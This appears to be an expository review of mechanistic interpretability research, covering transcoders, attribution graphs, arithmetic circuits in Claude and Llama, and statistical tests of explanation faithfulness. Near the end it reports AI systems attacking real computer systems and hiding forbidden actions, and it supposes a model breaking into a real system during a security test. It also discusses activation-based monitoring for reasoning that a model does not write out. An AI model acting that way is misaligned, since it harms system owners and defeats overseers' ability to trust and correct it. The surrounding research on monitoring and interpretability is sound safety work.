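When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to do arithmetic.

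However, the answer 98 is consistent with carrying, since both methods give 98 for 39 + 59. A better test would replace the 6-and-9 feature with one for numbers ending in 1 and 4. Both pairs give a last digit of 5, but only 6 and 9 produce a carry. The answer should fall to 85 if the carry comes from this step, but stay at 95 if the tens digit comes from a separate size estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6-and-9 feature active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When they replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Memorised sums would be unlikely to produce this result.

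### Substitutes and error terms

The features in these studies are not Claude's own neurons. They belong to a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, that Anthropic trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the substitute computes feature activations $a^\ell$ and an imitation $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the MLP block's output $y^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

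JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. A feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of every later block. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ while penalising the number of active features. The version for Claude has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

A model that runs on these imitations in place of its MLP blocks is called a replacement model. The best one for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every block, calculated from the original model's run on that prompt. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from this run. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but because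 the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

The corrected model is linear between features, apart from each feature's threshold, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by a connection weight. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its error terms are nodes with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them. To make the graph readable, the researchers remove weak connections and group similar features by hand. The graph cannot show why attention heads attend where they do. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

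Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the original model. When they made the same change in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. Some apparent confirmations are automatic, because the interventions hold a range of layers at altered values and features inside that range must respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as answers of 98 and 91 to 36 + 59.

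### How a substitute can mislead

A substitute can imitate a block's outputs by a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The original network takes the absolute value of each input separately, using $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same separate units. When Olah made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder also learned a unit that detected this input and produced the whole output for it. The penalty on active features favours this solution because one active unit replaces three.

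Suppose, to simplify, that this unit sets each of the first three outputs to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. On the repeated input, all three are 1, which is correct. If $x_1$ falls to 0.5, the original network outputs 0.5, 1 and 1, but the unit sets all three outputs to 0.5. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network's second output depends on its first input.

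Olah could largely remove the extra unit by also training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. But Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where the same neurons help represent many features.

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation look shorter than it is, because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of logical operations, where the transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step paths. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A transcoder without layer-skipping showed a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features of the first layer. The paths for 36 + 59 might therefore look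 shorter and more parallel than they are in Claude.

Lookup table features could also come from the transcoder that stands in for the model's MLP blocks. The argument that a sum needs an intermediate step applies to neurons that only add their inputs. Llama's MLP blocks are gated, so each neuron multiplies two different values computed from the residual stream, and a product can avoid the need for that step. A transcoder's features cannot multiply values in this way, so a transcoder trained on a gated model would need lookup features even if the model itself did not.

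Researchers can avoid these problems by using the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to form a nearly perfect circuit for subject-verb agreement. The paper argues that researchers had underrated neurons, partly because they measured the MLP block's output instead of the neurons' activations. A circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error, although each neuron may still have several unrelated roles.

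### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Differences between models cannot fully explain why the three accounts differ, because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that heuristics and circles can describe the same neurons.

Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 and converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and could find the answer by moving halfway round. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. When they did this with month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months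 after October, it still output the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into the correct month.

Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-10 group add up to an arrow that points to 2 on a circle of ten, and the period-2 group's arrow points to "even".

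Of the two neurons in the period-2 group, one responds to an even number plus an odd one, and the other to two even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would call each neuron a heuristic about whether numbers are odd or even, while Feucht and colleagues treat the pair as the two directions of one circle. Ablating both neurons moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as either description predicts.

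A result from *ADAG* (2026), an automatic method for grouping and labelling the parts of a circuit, can also be interpreted as support for either explanation. For 18 + 24 in a chat version of the same Llama model, the method found a group labelled "sums near 42", and *ADAG* presents such groups as confirmation of the bag of heuristics. But this group is active when the sum is around 40 or around 140, which would be odd for a rule about size but is expected from a circle with a period of 100.

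Ameisen and colleagues also see their two paths as roughly a high-precision and a low-precision version of the clock. But some important features in Claude do not fit the clock, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, because these numbers do not recur at regular intervals. Feucht and colleagues also think they missed neurons with long periods, since keeping only the 28 neurons they had found did the most harm when both numbers were large. Circles therefore seem to organise many of the heuristics, but probably not all.

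### Interventions that would separate the accounts

The main disagreement is whether the neurons add angles or apply separately learned rules. Llama's gated neurons could in principle add angles, because they multiply two factors, and the trigonometric formulas multiply a function of one number by a function of the other. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, each factor depends on one number in about 17 of the 28 neurons, which would suit these formulas. But in ordinary addition, both factors depend on both numbers in all 28, so the exact computation is still unclear.

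Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by resetting the circles for the sum. This shows that later layers use the circles, but it doesn't show how the model computes them. The intervention required circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where much of the team works, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

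A more direct test would change one input's position on one circle. While the model computes 36 + 59, a researcher could move 36 to the position of 37 on the period-10 circle, leave its other positions unchanged, and measure where the sum falls on each circle. If the model adds angles, the sum should move one step on the period-10 circle, whatever the second number is. If it relies on separately learned rules, the shift should be clear for some second numbers and weak or absent for others. A uniform shift across all second numbers would be strong evidence that the model adds angles. Failure to find one would be hard to interpret, because no number has this combination of positions.

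### Whether a bag of heuristics is an algorithm

In a broad sense, a bag of heuristics is an algorithm because it follows a definite procedure. It checks which rules apply, adds up their votes for each candidate answer, and outputs the candidate with the most votes. Memorisation does not disqualify it, since the addition method that children learn at school also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums.

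If any procedure that produces an answer counts as an algorithm, we learn very little from being told that a model adds by an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" for a robust method that works for any numbers. Someone who knows that a model carries digits can work out what it should do with a new pair of numbers, whereas someone with a list of 3,200 neurons and their rules has to look up which ones apply and how much each contributes to the answer. A bag of heuristics also has no intermediate result, such as a carry, that a researcher could transplant to test the explanation. Calling it an algorithm also blurs the idea of a mistake, because even a wrong answer is the correct result of adding up the neurons' contributions.

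An exact method will also make mistakes if it runs on noisy representations, so mistakes alone do not show that a model relies on heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to the prompts Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but that these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. A noisy clock algorithm could also produce that pattern. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of a related task, compares several heuristics with the exact rule as explanations of models' behaviour. It acknowledges that its methods cannot identify a unique algorithm, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

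It is more useful to ask how much shorter a description can be than the list of rules. "Add the two numbers on circles with six periods" summarises the work of 28 neurons and lets researchers predict how they will respond to untested sums. Ameisen and colleagues suggest calling what they found in Claude a "graph of heuristics", because its rules feed into one another in a definite order. Researchers can therefore test the intermediate results, even if some of the steps are only lookups.

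## Predicting behaviour on new inputs as a test of an explanation

Geiger and colleagues treat predicting untested cases, such as new sums, as the main test of an algorithmic explanation. They accept the weak sense of implementation, but think a claim of implementation in this sense can be true without explaining much.

### What a good explanation should predict

Geiger and colleagues think a working map is enough to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one network at one moment, but that researchers almost never want only this. Researchers observe a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs and after further training. Most tasks are also open-ended, since no list of examples fully defines a task such as summarising a text.

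Hierarchical equality is again an example. Suppose a child can look at a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child uses the pairwise algorithm, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. If they fail, the internal state that seemed to represent "these two are the same" represents at most "these two faces are the same".

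This prediction depends on the system itself turning two matching arrows into the same internal value as two matching faces. Geiger and colleagues therefore want the algorithm to be implemented in structures native to how the system works. The shortcut circuit described earlier has no separate comparison of the second pair that it could reuse for arrows.

Geiger and colleagues don't say exactly which structures are native. Directions in activation space are one candidate, but they expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the kind of task. They also think simple, general algorithms are promising, since there is evidence that people and neural networks both generalise in ways that compress what they have learned. This leaves the criterion hard to apply in advance, and often the only way to find out whether a structure is native is to test predictions made from it.

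### Predicting a model's mistakes

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's mechanism on familiar prompts helps to predict when it will be wrong on unfamiliar ones. The experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat version of Meta's Llama 3.

In one of the five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed algorithm checks the price against each limit and answers "yes" if it is above the lower one and below the upper one. The familiar prompts give prices in dollars. The algorithm doesn't depend on the currency format, but changing the format reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, and adding typos reduced it to 80%. The other tasks were identifying indirect objects, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and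 following an instruction. The algorithms came from earlier research, and those for the last three tasks were only partial.

The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. In the indirect object task, the key variable is whether the correct name comes first or second. The researchers first used distributed alignment search on familiar sentences to find activations that carry this variable. When the model read an unfamiliar sentence, they copied those activations into its runs on several familiar sentences. If the correct name came second in the unfamiliar sentence, the model should then output the second name from each familiar sentence. The more often it did so, the more confident the researchers were that it had completed the unfamiliar sentence correctly.

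They compared this with two simpler approaches. One used the probability the model gave to its own answer, and the table shows the best of the four versions tried. The other trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, for example from activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores are AUROC values for ranking right answers above wrong ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Model's own confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
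|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| Instruction, longer text | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

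Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such comparisons. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, where the last-token probe beat it on price ranges (0.955 to 0.907) and the model's confidence beat it on multiple-choice questions (0.810 to 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice result reflects limited knowledge of the algorithm. Questions on law and algebra share a format, but the model presumably answers them in different ways.

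These results are good evidence that activations with a causal role in a task remain informative when the prompts change. They are weaker evidence for the particular algorithms, because Huang and colleagues did not test whether a rival algorithm would have predicted the mistakes equally well. The method also predicts only whether an answer is right, and it needs the activations from the model's run on the new prompt. Someone who fully understood the model's algorithm could predict the answer itself without running the model.

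For the indirect object score, the researchers also need to know whether the variable should be "first" or "second" before they can decide what the model should output after a transplant. The method lets them take this value from the unfamiliar sentence or from the model's answer to it. If they take it from the sentence, they have to solve the task themselves, which gives them information that the model's own confidence does not include.

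Some predictions succeeded without using the algorithm. Huang and colleagues also trained probes on background activations, which lie outside the directions assigned to the algorithm's variables, and these probes scored 0.837 on the factual task with different worked examples. The background activations may reflect how unusual or difficult a prompt is, which would help to predict mistakes whatever algorithm the model uses.

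Variables with higher interchange-intervention accuracy were generally better at predicting mistakes, but this relationship disappeared as the accuracy approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. An explanation can therefore be right about an early step without helping to predict failures that arise later.

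### A margin of error for a causal claim

An interchange-intervention accuracy of 95% comes from a finite number of trials, so the true figure may be different. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach a guaranteed margin of error. The researcher must first state how inputs and interventions will be chosen, and score every trial between 0 and 1. Let $\theta$ be the average score over all the trials that this procedure could produce, and $\hat\theta$ the average over the $n$ trials actually run. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

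$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a network gives the predicted output in 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen transplants. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{3.69/2000}$, or about 0.043. At that confidence level, the true accuracy is between 90.7% and 99.3%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 18,400 transplants.

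This calculation assumes that the researcher chose one explanation and the number of trials in advance. In practice, researchers often test many circuits and report the best one, or keep checking the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee gives wider margins for these cases. With 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, the margins are as follows.

| What the researcher did | Margin in percentage points |
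|---|---|
| Tested one explanation for a fixed number of trials | ±4.3 |
| Tested 100 explanations and reported the best | ±6.4 |
| Tested one explanation and was free to stop at any time | ±9.5 |

Another method adapts to how much the scores vary and needs far fewer trials when they are nearly all the same. Asiaee tested it on circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the original logit gap restored by patching the circuit's activations into a run on a corrupted sentence. For a circuit of 13 heads, showing that the average score was at least 90% took 102 trials with the adaptive method and 1,875 with the simpler one.

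Researchers can also look for failures by choosing some interventions more often than the stated procedure would. If they choose an intervention twice as often, they count each of its results half as much, so the average still describes the original population. In Asiaee's experiments, this method was more useful for finding failures than for confirming a high score.

The guarantee applies only to the stated procedure. Asiaee simplified a network for recognising handwritten digits by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activations varied most, then tested it by swapping a random selection of these units' activations between two images. The simplified and original networks agreed in 99.0% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A claim that the simplified network is "99% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the swapping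 rate.

An explanation with high average accuracy can also fail systematically on one kind of input. If 1% of the inputs are prices in an unfamiliar currency, an explanation could be wrong about all of them and still be 99% accurate. A sampling guarantee cannot rule this out, but a compact proof with a perfect score would, because it covers every input.

A guaranteed score also does not identify the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, a three-head circuit restored 96.4% of the logit gap and the 13-head circuit restored 97.2%. Asiaee's method guarantees at least 95% for both. The score is also capped at 100%, so a patch with an exaggerated effect counts as perfect. Asiaee states that the method addresses how to estimate a quantity from limited data, not whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

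### Explanations that agree until the input that matters

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two explanations that no ordinary test could separate. The researchers trained image classifiers on pictures of three coloured digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 examples, the classifiers made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind, which they could have achieved by reading either the digits' shapes or their colours. The researchers then edited single digits. The classifiers disagreed with the shape-based answer on 26% of these edits, and the colour-based answer disagreed with the shape-based answer equally often.

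More pictures of the original kind would not have helped. Suppose two explanations fit everything a researcher has observed but disagree about 20% of the possible interventions. Any prediction the researcher makes about one of those interventions contradicts at least one explanation. The researcher's error rates if the first explanation is true and if the second is true therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one is 10% or more. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds for any amount of observational data.

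Their remedy is to list the candidate explanations, find an intervention for which at least two make different predictions, run it, and discard every candidate whose prediction was wrong. The researcher repeats this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention. Several may be left, but anyone who wants only those predictions can use any of them. For the classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per picture.

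The guarantee fails if the true explanation is not on the list. In some networks, a pathway bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. The procedure could then end with a false guarantee and give no sign of the problem. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees. For a language model, nobody can be confident of having listed the right algorithm, so such random checks would be needed even when one candidate has beaten all the others.

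Different algorithms can give the same output on every input. To decide whether a price of 8 lies between 5 and 9, a model could check that 8 is above 5 and below 9. It could also find the midpoint, 7, and check that the price is less than 2 away from it. The two methods give the same answer for every price and every pair of limits, so predicting the model's answers correctly cannot show which one it uses. The methods do differ under intervention, because only the first has a variable for "above the lower limit" that a researcher could switch off.

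### The turn to practical aims

Pragmatists want explanations only for predicting and controlling a model, so the price example would not trouble them unless someone had a use for the difference.

Two leading laboratories have shifted their research aims in this practical direction. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. The team now tries to work directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI turns out well, and chooses those it is especially well placed to solve.

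Anthropic described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team had concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

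Lindsey gives two main practical reasons. First, reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitoring may therefore have to rely more on activations. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

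These two kinds of work require different things from an explanation. A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies misbehaviour. A probe could provide one even if nobody knew what algorithm the model was running, but its developers would have to keep checking that it still worked as the model and its uses changed.

An investigation needs more than a reliable signal. Suppose a model broke into a real system during a security test. It may have mistaken the system for part of the test, or it may have recognised that the system was real and ignored the restriction. Both explanations fit what it did, but they lead to different predictions about training it to recognise real systems, which would address the problem only if the model had made a mistake. A pragmatist therefore has good reason to care which explanation is right, because the company could otherwise choose the wrong repair.

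Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's future behaviour. Geiger and colleagues count this among the predictions a good explanation should allow, but Huang and colleagues did not test it, because they varied the prompts and kept the same model. Neither laboratory's change of priorities is evidence that a full account of a model's algorithms is impossible, since a team may reasonably postpone a long project to deal with urgent problems.

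### The realist case

Realists hold that a network's behaviour has a definite explanation to be discovered. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which consists of the computations it performs on its learned representations. The researcher's job is to extract this "ur-explanation", and an explanation that predicts every output can still fail to capture it.

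They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful over a stated range of data to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer closely match the model's activations there. The two methods for checking a price would be equally faithful behaviourally, but a particular model might match only one of them layer by layer.

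Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can recognise a faithful explanation, adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam and others argued that scientific theories' success in predicting new phenomena would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true. Likewise, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data is reason to think its representations correspond to real structure in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer and holds up under interventions, there is reason to think it approximately matches the network's own explanation. They suggest Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition as an example.

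The strength of this argument depends on how often wrong explanations pass the same tests. Suppose exactly one of 100 candidate explanations is right. If the right one always passes and each wrong one has a 5% chance of passing, about five wrong ones will pass too. A candidate that passes then has only about a 17% chance of being right. With a stricter test that each wrong explanation has only a 0.1% chance of passing, that figure rises to about 91%.

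Experiments described earlier suggest that wrong explanations often pass easy tests. Flexible alignment maps fitted an algorithm to untrained models, though the fit failed when the test used new names, and small XOR networks had thousands of perfect interpretations. A wrong explanation would be much less likely to predict the activations in many layers on inputs unlike those used to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the statistical tests now in use may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

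They also conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique, but their argument does not establish this. Predictive success can show at most that an explanation is approximately true, and several explanations can be approximately true at once. For modular addition, both the clock algorithm and the more abstract Chinese remainder account can be approximately true. A record of every multiplication in a run would match the activations perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this as an explanation too, but not a good one, because it is neither short nor illuminating.

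Their standard for a good explanation brings them closer to the pragmatists. They accept that the best explanation depends on what concepts its readers already have and what they want to do with it. Someone who needs a safety guarantee may require much more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They also agree that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". They remain realists only in claiming that, for a given purpose and precision, the network's internal workings determine whether an explanation is faithful.

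That claim could be true but of little use if networks rely on concepts that people cannot grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They do not argue for the conjecture itself, and leave it to others to prove or refute.
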